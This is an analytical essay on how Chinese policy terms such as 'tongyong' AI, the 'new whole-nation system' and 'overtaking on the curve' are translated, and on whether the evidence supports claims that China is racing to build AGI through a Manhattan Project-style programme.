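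CSET's study of Chinese AGI research nevertheless opens by stating that China announced its intent to create AGI in the 2017 plan, and later says the plan named general AI as "a key to dominating world AI". No translation of the box item supports either statement. The study's own evidence is a collection of 850 scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 on what its researchers judged to be precursors of AGI, such as reasoning, memory and learning from a few examples. They deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine applications, so the collection can't show how much of Chinese AI research is aimed at AGI. But it is reasonable to conclude from these papers, without the 2017 plan, that many Chinese scientists were working on the ingredients of general AI.

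The plan's section on basic theory has a better passage to cite as evidence of AGI. It calls for hybrid intelligence "where learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That is a striking ambition for 2017, but it concerns systems that combine people and machines, and the box describes the same field as one where "the human is in the loop".

Johnson relies instead on a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". He takes this and the box item as proof that the plan made "generalizable intelligence" a core research target. The Chinese word there is fanhua (泛化), a technical term for how well a model performs on data it did not see in training. Even a program that only reads X-rays needs to generalise in this sense. Later in the article, Johnson writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" tongyong rengong zhineng by name, although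 the six characters are in the item he quoted.

### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, to discuss the economy. Its readout includes the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. In it, the leaders called for attention to developing tongyong AI, for an ecosystem for innovation, and for attention to preventing risks. The sentence follows a passage on electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids.

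ChinaTalk's first report, Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, used "general artificial intelligence" in the translated passage and "AGI" in the headline and commentary. The term had apparently never appeared in a statement attributed to Xi before, but the report listed earlier official uses, including a 2019 opinion article in the state prosecutors' newspaper about criminal responsibility for acts by "AGI robots". A robot that raises the question of criminal responsibility is closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot, so the stronger sense was already circulating among Chinese officials.

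Heide was more careful with the wording in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The article used "general AI" and listed three possible translations in a footnote. It described the readout as the start of a "clear policy shift" towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. As further evidence, it cited two documents that Beijing's city government issued in the following weeks, with plans to pool computing power for developers of large models, find them better training data and fund research on reasoning. The article's conclusion holds under either translation because it requires only that Chinese officials had begun to back large, general models, and the city's measures show that they had.

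In 2025, ChinaTalk staged a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic about the stronger claim, that the leaders had adopted AGI as a goal. The Believer argues that AGI was all anyone in the field was talking about in the spring of 2023, so leaders who put this term in a major readout must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that the leaders may have been thinking mostly of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation.

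The Skeptic then cites the Party's own explanation, an opinion article in the Party newspaper People's Daily. According to ChinaTalk, the article appeared a couple of months after the meeting, referred to the Politburo's sentence and explained how general-purpose AI differs from specialised AI. It described systems that can do many kinds of task and put general-purpose AI in its "early stages". This implies that general-purpose AI already existed in mid-2023, which suits ChatGPT better than a machine with the full range of human abilities.

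This is good evidence, though the contrast between general and specialised proves little by itself, because English-language writers introduce AGI with the same contrast. State media were also less consistent than the Skeptic implies. Heide found that Economic Daily, another state newspaper, quoted the same Politburo sentence and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity go well beyond being useful for many tasks. The Believer could have cited that article but instead cites a later one, from February 2025, in which Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily of a transition from "weak AI to strong AI".

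The bureaucracy's response to the sentence suggests the modest reading. The industry ministry included tongyong AI in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case because it saw no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, by which it meant machines surpassing people in nearly every field within years. That is a demanding test, since a government could want AGI in the long run and put a little money into it without holding that belief.

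The translation also affects hopes of cooperation on safety, because the sentence ends by mentioning risk. In a 2023 report, ChinaTalk asked whether Xi was a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and whether the Politburo could solve the alignment problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Those questions make sense if the leaders were worried about AGI. If they meant general-purpose AI, the risks could just as well be fraud, or chatbots that contradict the Party. The Beijing city government's measures cover both kinds of concern. They encourage work on aligning models with human intent, and they require security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the ability to sway public opinion on a large scale.

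### "Explore" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

Three years later, China's State Council used the term in the 15th Five-Year Plan, in chapter 12, on the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The sentence is 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径. The first half encourages innovation in multimodal AI (for images and sound as well as text), agents, AI for robots, and swarm intelligence. The second half is, word for word, "explore tongyong AI development path".

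Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the draft's clause into English on 5 March in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The consultancy Trivium China translated it for subscribers in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, as did Concordia AI in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Austrian chamber of commerce hosts a long translation by Euclera. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Johanna Costigan and Paul Triolo gave the term opposite meanings.

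| Source | The clause in English |
| --- | --- |
| Xinhua | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" |
| Triolo, in DigiChina | "explore" the development of "artificial general intelligence" |
| Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
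| Euclera | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

Xinhua's version is the best single piece of evidence for the AGI reading, because the agency could have written "general-purpose AI", which would have alarmed fewer foreigners. Still, the translation doesn't establish what the drafters meant, and a translator in a hurry may have used the most familiar equivalent. Costigan is too categorical when she says the term "translates to 'general-purpose' AI". In her own commentary, she treats the clause as a guarded acknowledgement of AGI that was included in the five-year plan but not in the government's work report for 2026.

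Some of the differences do not involve tongyong. Euclera added "actively". Three of the versions use "towards", which implies that general AI does not exist yet, whereas the Chinese could also describe an existing technology that needs further development.

The surrounding text gives some support to both readings. In the next sentence, as Euclera translates it, the drafters promote "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries. The Chinese almost certainly uses tongyong there too, as does a similar 2025 phrase from the industry ministry (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). This arguably favors "general-purpose," since a word is unlikely to change its meaning from one sentence to the next. But one could also argue that if the drafters had meant only general-purpose models, they would have had no reason to write a separate clause about exploring how to develop them.

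Two other passages make the AGI reading somewhat more likely. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths" to tongyong AI (探索通用人工智能新路径), namely embodied AI, which learns through a robot's body, and brain-inspired systems. The national clause has nearly the same wording and follows a list that includes embodied AI. The search for new paths suggests a goal beyond existing AI. The second passage is in the five-year plan's box on frontier science, which lists a goal under brain research to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Costigan wrote that the clause in chapter 12 was as close as the plan came to mentioning AGI, but the box arguably comes closer, and its verb, "build", is firmer.

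The clause drew some attention on LessWrong, where many people think AGI would be the most important invention in history. The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* treated it as a commitment. The poster admitted that AGI took up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document, and guessed that the drafters didn't understand what AGI would mean. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was probably the better translation. The poster agreed that this "certainly changes things".

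The poster later withdrew part of that concession because the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Five-year plans commit the state's resources and usually affect which provincial leaders are promoted. The point is fair, since an old term can gain weight when it moves into a more important document. The commenter ended by calling the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and was reluctant to conclude much from a machine translation.

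Neither of them discussed the verb, which is the weakest part of the post's headline. To "explore" paths is a weaker commitment than to "declare" development. The plan's drafters attached no date, budget or measure of success to the clause, although Chinese planners readily set numerical targets elsewhere, such as those for adoption in the AI Plus policy. Trivium China and Concordia both leaned toward "AGI" in translating the clause, but stressed that "exploring" is cautious. Trivium took the wording as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that making current models larger is the only route to more general AI. Concordia added that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English.

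### Johnson's case from the policy record

Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation came out several months before the five-year plan, and most of his argument doesn't depend on the 2017 box. He argues that AGI moved from an implicit aim to an explicit goal through a series of programmes. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed Zhu's institute in 2020. In 2023, the city issued measures on general AI, Anhui province issued a three-year plan, and a competition in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai divided the field into five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

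These programmes are Johnson's best evidence. They give public money to tongyong AI by name, and it is hard to see why Shanghai would need a brain-inspired subfield if it only wanted a good chatbot. Johnson also makes the sensible point that using AI across the economy and pursuing frontier research can support each other, so evidence of the first is not evidence against the second. Chan's testimony to Congress is open to this objection. A month after the five-year plan came out, he said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use. He may well be right about their priorities, but the state could have both aims, and by then its main planning document had a clause that Xinhua itself translated with "artificial general intelligence".

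Johnson's case is weaker for the central government, where he needs it most. He quotes the industry ministry's 2025 phrase about general-purpose and industry-specific large models and concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system" of industrial strategy. The ministry was referring to the kind of large models that companies already sold. He quotes passages from the AI Plus policy on agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", which he calls "AGI-adjacent", but no sentence containing the term AGI. He finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, again without the term. He leaves out the one text from the top leadership that did contain it, the readout of April 2023.

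### What the three texts can settle

"General AI" is the safest translation of tongyong rengong zhineng in all three texts because, like the Chinese, it can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence. Even with this translation, CSET's claim about 2017 does not hold, but Heide's claim of a policy shift in 2023 does.

The LessWrong headline depends on both a particular translation and a stronger verb. Translating the term in the 2026 clause as "AGI" supports the statement that Beijing wants researchers to look for ways to develop AGI, while "general-purpose AI" supports the statement that Beijing wants more capable and versatile systems. Neither translation supports the claim that China is racing to build AGI by a certain date. The texts also don't establish that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI. Anyone claiming that would have to show that "general-purpose AI"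 is the only possible translation, and would still have to account for Zhu's institute and the local programmes.

The wording can't show what Chinese leaders expect AI to become or what they may be funding in secret. ChinaTalk suggested watching for both a sharp concentration of money and computing power and a change of tone in public statements. In early 2025, it found that China's AI chips were spread over many small clusters, many of them underused.

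## The "new whole-nation system" and talk of a Chinese Manhattan Project

The Chinese Communist Party uses the term 新型举国体制 (xinxing juguo tizhi), literally "new-type whole-country system", for organising state and market resources around priority technologies. A government in a hurry to build AGI would have to concentrate money, computing power and talent in this way. The system's best-known precedent is the programme that gave China nuclear weapons in the 1960s, which makes it easy to draw a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme, and one of its members said that China was already racing towards AGI.

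### From the bomb programme to the megaprojects

The older term, without the "new", is juguo tizhi. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung et al., 2023) describes it as a way of making teams from rival ministries work on one national goal, with first claim on the scarcest people and equipment. In 1962, after China's break with the Soviet Union, the Party set up a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, which coordinated 26 ministries and 900 organisations. Between 1964 and 1970 China tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb and launched its first satellite. Chinese writers call these achievements "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Juguo tizhi also refers to the state system that selects and trains Olympic athletes.

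The phrase "new whole-nation system" was in use by 2011, when China's science ministry held a seminar on it, according to Naughton and colleagues. In 2012 the Central Committee and the State Council applied it to 16 "megaprojects", large state research programmes that ran from 2006 to 2020. The system is often dated to 2019, when a Central Committee plenum adopted it as an official objective. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* connects its introduction around that year to the threat of exclusion from Western technology. American export controls on advanced chips came years after the 2011 seminar, so they can't explain the phrase's origin, though they probably explain its prominence.

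The Party explains what is new about the system mostly in terms of markets. In September 2022 Xi chaired a meeting that adopted a document on improving the system, and the published excerpts give the market a "decisive role" in allocating resources. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, draws on Chinese analysts to describe two practical differences between the old and new systems. The state used to give a project to a single research institute in most cases. Now organisations from many industries are supposed to compete for a place on the team. The state also wants markets to supply more of the money. Cheung's example is the Chang'e 4 landing on the far side of the Moon, a mission that accepted research bids from outside the aerospace industry.

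### What the renderings suggest about command

The Central Committee used the term in its October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which exist in two English versions. Xinhua released the official one, CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), on the same day as the Chinese text. CSET made its own, CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), because its translation manager thought the official English "glosses over much of the nuance". Researchers also choose their own translations of the term. Groenewegen-Lau (2024), for example, uses "whole-of-nation" in the title of *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, a brief for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin.

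| Source | 新型举国体制 in English |
| --- | --- |
| Naughton and colleagues; Groenewegen-Lau | "new-style whole-of-nation system" |
| Cheung | "New Whole-of-Nation System" |
| Jamestown Foundation | "new national system" |
| CSET | "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" |
| CPC Central Committee, official English | "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" |

Juguo (举国) means "the whole country", and tizhi (体制) means an institutional system or structure. The Chinese phrase contains no word for mobilising, leveraging, resources or capabilities, so "new whole-nation system" is the closest English translation.

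"Whole-of-nation" means the same but sounds like total war, with every factory and laboratory enlisted. Some Chinese specialists warn against using the system so broadly. Naughton and colleagues quote Qin Wenbo of the Shanghai Academy of Sciences, who wants to "prevent excessive generalization" of it. They also cite Li Zhe, a science policy researcher, who considers it generally unsuitable for commercial competition and open-ended basic research. "Whole" describes where the state may look for resources and gives little indication of how much of the country it will enlist.

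Jamestown's "new national system" is accurate but conveys very little. Without an explanation, a reader could take it to mean a new constitution. CSET's version at least indicates the system's purpose, but "leveraging" is business jargon and barely suggests that the Party is in command.

The official English translation is the most explicit about mobilisation, which is unexpected because Mokry found that Beijing's own translators tend to tone down the Chinese, and CSET made its version to recover what they had lost. A few words later, the official version is the milder one, as usual. The drafters call for 超常规措施, measures "beyond the usual", which the official version translates as "unconventional measures" and CSET as "extraordinary measures". The Chinese allows both readings, but in English "unconventional" could mean a new way of awarding grants, while "extraordinary" suggests emergency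 powers.

All these translations are defensible, and the choice between them changes the tone more than the substance. Each is compatible with the claim that the Party means to direct laboratories, companies and money towards technologies it has chosen. None of them shows how many technologies it has chosen or whether AGI is one of them, and answering those questions requires looking at how the system works.

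### Commissions, laboratories and consortia

The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that Beijing created in March 2023, is at the top of the system. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, who spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff and now sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. The commission sets national research tasks and coordinates the national laboratories, with the science ministry as its secretariat. By mid-2024 more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions.

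Naughton and colleagues count it as the fourth body of its kind. The first was Zhou Enlai's, the second followed the Western sanctions of 1989, and the third followed the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. All three came out of a security crisis and had a strong military purpose, so it would be naive to treat the present one as ordinary industrial policy.

Much of the work takes place in innovation consortia. The government sets a target, most often a finished product, and makes one organisation responsible for reaching it. That organisation then brings in universities, laboratories, and state and private firms. Research institutes earn rewards for meeting technical targets, and academic papers count for less. Officials also publish lists of technical problems and invite anyone to propose solutions. According to Naughton and colleagues, some local governments have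 even asked citizens which technologies to declare emergency bottlenecks.

The definition gives the market a decisive role, but there is little sign of this in the membership of one of their cases, a consortium for gallium nitride devices, which are useful in 5G base stations and military equipment. The consortium has 21 participants under the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. They include four research institutes, all belonging to that group, and 11 enterprises, two of them private.

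Cheung reports that there are about two dozen consortia at the central level, led by state-owned enterprises, and thousands of looser ones in the provinces. The central consortia work in areas such as industrial software, machine tools, new energy, advanced materials and carbon capture. The item on his list closest to AI is "computing power networks", which link data centres.

Private companies can have a much larger role than the gallium nitride case suggests. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Party counts some firms, including the electronics company Huawei, as "national strategic scientific and technological forces", alongside elite universities and national laboratories.

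### What the system has and has not achieved

Beijing credits the system with the Chang'e lunar missions, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 passenger jet. Groenewegen-Lau accepts that the earlier megaprojects produced successes but doubts that the present system concentrates resources as its name implies. There is no public shortlist of priorities. Naughton and two colleagues pieced together a list of about 50 technologies, which Groenewegen-Lau considers far too many to concentrate resources on. Data on research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear order of priority either.

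He compares the system with China's Olympic programme, where the state runs training and selection and measures success against foreign competitors. In industry, the measure is exports rather than medals. The comparison explains much about batteries and solar panels, but less about inventions that nobody sells yet.

He argues that the weak point is the stage between research and mass production. China publishes many highly cited papers and is very good at manufacturing proven products at scale. It has more trouble turning its own discoveries into products, because universities and companies have little contact and companies leave risky basic research to the state.

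Groenewegen-Lau's brief for IGCC and MERICS ends by predicting that the system will work best where China can copy an established technology, as it did with atomic bombs, satellites and high-speed rail. It credits China's success in solar panels, electric vehicles, telecommunications and digital platforms much more to private entrepreneurs, and puts AI among the future industries that need corporate initiative. DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund and became famous a year after the brief, fits that prediction. The two categories sometimes overlap, as they presumably do for Huawei's 5G technology. The brief lists it as a success of the megaprojects, but the conclusion counts telecommunications equipment as a success of private enterprise.

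Cheung is more impressed, and thinks a China able to combine original research with its industrial strength would be a "formidable global challenger" to the United States. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners controlled, and by 2023 Chinese media counted only 14 remaining. The drop is encouraging, but Chinese media have an interest in reporting progress, and the count doesn't show how much of it was due to the whole-nation system. Another Chinese assessment in 2023 expected the country's integrated circuits and operating systems, both basic to AI, to still trail the world's leaders in 2030.

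### The commission's proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000. In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all 12 commissioners endorsed 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first of those ten called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The program would give leading AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear government contracts and assign their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating.

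The recommendation was for an American project and does not mention China. It was Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, who told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells software to the US government. Readers who saw his statement alongside the recommendation could easily conclude that the commission had found a Chinese Manhattan Project and wanted to match it.

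The label also fitted the American proposal loosely. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He called AGI "the direction that everyone is headed". The newsletter Transformer reported that the AI policy analyst Dean Ball thought the Manhattan Project was more a throwaway line to attract attention than a serious proposal. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) supported American leadership in AGI but preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it had drawn on all of society.

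### Lovely's audit

Garrison Lovely read the commission's report on the day it came out to find the evidence for Helberg's statement. In Obsolete he wrote that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in sections that recommend racing to build it. He found summaries of how China wants to develop its AI industry and protect it from American restrictions, but little analysis of what China wants from AI. He objected that a commissioner had made a grave claim that the report did not support, and that Reuters had printed it unchallenged. He did not rule out that China was pursuing AGI.

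The commission's executive summary agrees with his account. None of its findings on AI mention AGI. They cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, and list military uses such as autonomous vehicles and cognitive warfare. The summary describes "rapid advancements" and "noteworthy investments" and concludes that China is having "mixed success". It says the United States leads in models and in total computing power.

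The summary does contain strong claims about Chinese ambition. In the introduction, the commissioners write that China wants "global dominance in key sectors", including AI. The abstract of the technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), refers to the advantages that Xi's China sees in seizing the innovation "high ground". That is probably a translation of zhigaodian (制高点), the "commanding heights" of the 2017 plan. A commissioner could infer that China wants AGI by assuming that anyone who wants to dominate AI must want its most powerful form, but Helberg presented this inference as a fact.

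One limit of Lovely's audit is that the commissioners received classified briefings, and their letter to Congress allows for a classified annex. Helberg may have known something he could not publish. If so, the public cannot judge it, and there is no hint of it in the commission's unclassified findings.

Lovely also found errors that suggest haste. The commission's report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a "closed model" when it is a company. The report's inconsistent definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first requirement but not the second, which makes it hard to tell who is ahead in a race to build AGI.

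### Testing the comparison

The best argument for speaking of a Chinese Manhattan Project comes from the Party's own history. China built its atomic bomb under juguo tizhi, the "whole-nation system", so Americans who associate the phrase with the bomb programme are right. The present commission has the same basic design as the one that ran that programme. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Party presents the new system as a modernised version of the Mao-era practice of concentrating resources to "accomplish big things". Xi invoked the new system when he spoke to the Politburo about AI in April 2025.

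Whether the Manhattan Project reference describes a present-day AGI programme depends on how closely China's effort resembles the original in secrecy, focus on a single goal, central control and funding.

The whole-nation system does resemble the Manhattan Project in its secrecy. Beijing generally treats the details of the consortia as classified. It has never published its science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035, and the membership of the central commission, apart from Ding, is mostly unknown. The science minister said in 2024 that the commission had approved several major projects, but according to Cheung only one of them, on deep mineral resources, had become public. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out a secret AGI project, but they cannot infer one from the secrecy, because it also covers projects on machine parts and carbon fibre.

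The Manhattan Project had a single aim, to build one kind of weapon, and this is where the comparison is weakest. In the October 2025 proposals, the sentence about the whole-nation system and extraordinary measures names six fields, and AI is not among them. They are integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is open-ended ("such as"), and chips and software obviously serve AI, but the proposals name AI separately, three items later, under "Digital China". There they call for breakthroughs in basic theory and for the use of AI across industry, culture and government. They also set a competitive goal, which in both English versions concerns putting AI to use. CSET's translation has "seize the high ground" in AI's "industrial applications", which the official English softens to gaining "the edge".

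China's system has strong central control on paper but is less centralized in practice than the Manhattan Project, which one army general ran. Ding's commission can issue binding documents in its own name, which the groups it replaced could not do. Below it, however, the science ministry has to steer dozens of national projects and thousands of consortia, many of which local governments set up for their own reasons. Groenewegen-Lau describes the result as "fragmented across many partially overlapping platforms".

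Central government spending is also evidence against the claim of a central crash programme. The megaproject for new-generation AI, which the State Council added to the national list in 2017, is the nearest thing to a central AI programme that Beijing has announced. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's 2025 dialogue put it at about $300 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $30 billion today, a hundred times as much. But the $300 million leaves out spending by companies and local governments, and the whole-nation system is supposed to draw on both. The figure is therefore poor evidence against the claim that China as a whole is investing heavily in AI.

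The writer Gwern Branwen made a more sweeping denial in a comment that Lovely reprinted: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project." He was summarising what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024. Hsu's contacts expected China to let the Americans go first, then catch up cheaply a few years later. Gwern considered Hsu a hawk on China, which makes the report more interesting than it would be from a dove. But the account is secondhand, and it dates from before DeepSeek's models changed opinions in both countries about how far behind China was.

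Some Chinese writers prefer a comparison with the Apollo programme. Because the consortia's details are secret, the scholar Changhai Zhu used Apollo to explain how a government can act as general contractor and divide the work among competing bidders. Apollo was public and relied on many private contractors, so it fits the official account of the "new" system better than the Manhattan Project does. Apollo was also a race, so hawks who say China is racing to develop AI could use it to make nearly the same argument.

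### The lithography project

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where engineers had built a prototype machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes such machines commercially. People with knowledge of the project, speaking anonymously, compared it to the Manhattan Project. Reuters does not quote a Chinese phrase behind the comparison, and no official or document in the story uses it.

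The details of the chip project justify the Manhattan Project comparison better than anything known about Chinese AGI research. Former ASML engineers worked in the compound under false names and carried matching identity cards. Recruits from abroad could receive signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, under a semiconductor strategy that state media say Ding runs. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip. The government wanted a working chip by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

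Almost two years earlier, the brief for IGCC and MERICS had suggested that lithography might suit the whole-nation approach because there was already an established technology to copy. The Shenzhen project also fits that reasoning, since its team was taking apart older ASML machines. No AGI exists yet to copy in this way, though Chinese developers can certainly learn from American models.

The machines would make chips for AI as well as for phones and weapons, so success would remove one of the main obstacles to training larger models in China. The story also shows that Beijing can keep a large project secret for years, which weakens any argument that a Chinese AGI programme can't exist because nobody has seen it. But the project is to build a machine for printing circuits, so a headline calling it a Chinese "Manhattan Project" is not evidence for Helberg's claim.

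### The commission's view in 2026

In March 2026, the same month as the five-year plan with its clause on general AI, the commission published a staff paper called *Two Loops*. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but it attributes China's advantage to the use of freely available Chinese models in industry. It argues that these models take less computing power to deploy, and that using them across the country's factories generates industrial data that competitors lack. Even successful controls on the computing power for training models might not stop China from building this advantage.

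This does not rule out a secret AGI programme, but it is a different threat from the one Helberg described and calls for a different response. If China's lead comes from using AI in manufacturing, the United States could build AGI first and still face that lead.

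## "Overtaking on the curve", leapfrogging and first-mover advantage

Talk of a Chinese Manhattan Project comes mostly from Americans, but Chinese officials do use racing metaphors. English-language writers sometimes quote these as evidence that Beijing means to pass the United States in AI. The same phrases are common in Chinese writing on subjects unrelated to AI or the United States.

### Four stock phrases

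| Chinese | Word for word | Usual sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 弯道超车 (wandao chaoche) | overtake on a bend | gain on a leader at a time of upheaval |
| 换道超车 (huandao chaoche) | change lanes and overtake | get ahead by backing a different technology |
| 跨越式发展 (kuayueshi fazhan) | stride-across development | advance fast by skipping stages |
| 先发优势 (xianfa youshi) | start-first advantage | the benefits of an early start |

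A slower car that has little chance of passing a faster one on a straight road may get past on a bend, where the leader has to brake. In wandao chaoche ("overtaking on the curve"), the bend usually stands for the arrival of a new technology. The image is of a reckless move, since China's road traffic law prohibits overtaking on bends.

Xi Jinping used the phrase about the internet in April 2016. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), he called China a latecomer that had been online for only about 20 years, and said he hoped it could overtake on the bend in some fields and some respects. He named no rival in that sentence, and "some" makes the hope fairly modest.

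Electric cars are the standard example of changing lanes. Chinese carmakers had little prospect of matching foreign petrol engines, so the government backed battery and hybrid cars instead, starting a programme in 2009 and subsidising buyers. China now has more of these cars on its roads than any other country.

In kuayueshi fazhan, the verb kuayue (跨越) means to stride across something, such as a river or a gap. It is usually translated as "leapfrog", after the children's game in which one player jumps over another. Economists use "leapfrogging" both for a poor country skipping a stage that rich countries went through and for a new firm overtaking the dominant one. The Chinese phrase is closer to skipping a stage. For example, the Party's leaders made "leapfrog development" a goal for Tibet in 2010, though Tibet was not expected to overtake richer regions such as Shanghai.

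Officials use the same verb for almost any rapid improvement. After Xi's internet speech, the chief engineer of a state electronics group told Wenhui Bao (2016), a Shanghai newspaper, that a "new spring" had come for the sector's leap in development. In *加快建设教育强国*, an education article reprinted by a Zhangjiajie college for its Party study group in 2025, Xi credits China with a "historic leap" (历史性跨越) in access to schooling. In its 2025 AI Plus policy, China's State Council calls for a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", Marxist vocabulary for economic change.

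Some writers on AI use "leapfrog development" as part of a longer stock formula. In *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Gao Lei and colleagues (2021) justify work on AI chips and software by saying that it will bring leapfrog development, upgrade industry and raise overall productivity. A commentary on the Chinese technology website Laoyaoba lists the same three benefits in nearly the same words. Both texts repeat the same slogan, so they are not independent evidence of an intention to leapfrog.

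Xianfa youshi is a term from business and economics, and "first-mover advantage" translates it well. Its counterpart is houfa youshi (后发优势), the latecomer's advantage of copying what others have already proved. Steve Hsu's Chinese contacts expected China to use this second advantage by letting the Americans go first in AI and then catching up cheaply. When the Central Committee called in October 2015 for growth that made more use of first-mover advantage, it was referring to the whole economy.

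### Leaping from behind in the 2017 plan

The State Council mentioned leapfrogging twice in its 2017 plan's survey of China's position. In DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), it first claims that China is "initially possessing the capability for leapfrog development" in fields that include reasoning and swarm intelligence. It ends the survey by calling for a general rise in national competitiveness and, again, for "leapfrog development".

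Between these two passages the drafters admit how far behind China is. Besides the gaps in algorithms and high-end chips, they list weaknesses in basic theory, materials and software, and they write that the supply of top AI talent is "far from meeting demand". *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report on AI in the Chinese military, cites LinkedIn data from early 2017 showing 850,000 AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. The real gap was probably smaller, because LinkedIn was more popular with American professionals, but the drafters clearly thought there was one.

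These admissions are consistent with the talk of "leapfrog development". A country already in front would have no stages to skip, so the phrase implies that China is behind. Because it conveys both weakness and ambition, it is a mistake to quote it only as a boast, or to quote the admissions as evidence that the drafters had no great ambitions.

The survey in the Chinese text names no rival more specific than the developed countries, and China's own competitiveness is supposed to leap. DigiChina's "leapfrog" is a defensible translation because it is the normal term in development economics, but readers who think of the game will wonder which country China means to jump over. "Rapid development that skips stages" avoids the problem. With this wording, the passages still support the claim that China wanted to catch up fast and compete. The same survey also discusses seizing the initiative in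 international competition, so the plan was not purely domestic. But the leapfrog passages alone don't show that China planned to pass the United States.

Kania added the United States in her commentary on the plan, but only as a country that China was "potentially surpassing". Her Strategy Bridge article on Chinese military innovation, *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, left out "potentially". It said that China's leaders intended to use a first-mover advantage to become the premier AI innovator by 2030, "surpassing the U.S. in the process", which made a possible result part of the plan. The matching sentence in *Battlefield Singularity*, from November, includes "potentially" again.

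### General Liu's missing rival

On 22 October 2017 the state broadcaster CCTV ran a story headlined 刘国治中将：军事智能化发展是我军弯道超车的战略机遇 ("Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi: The development of military intelligentization is a strategic opportunity for our ..."). Liu directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. "Intelligentization" roughly means the use of AI in war.

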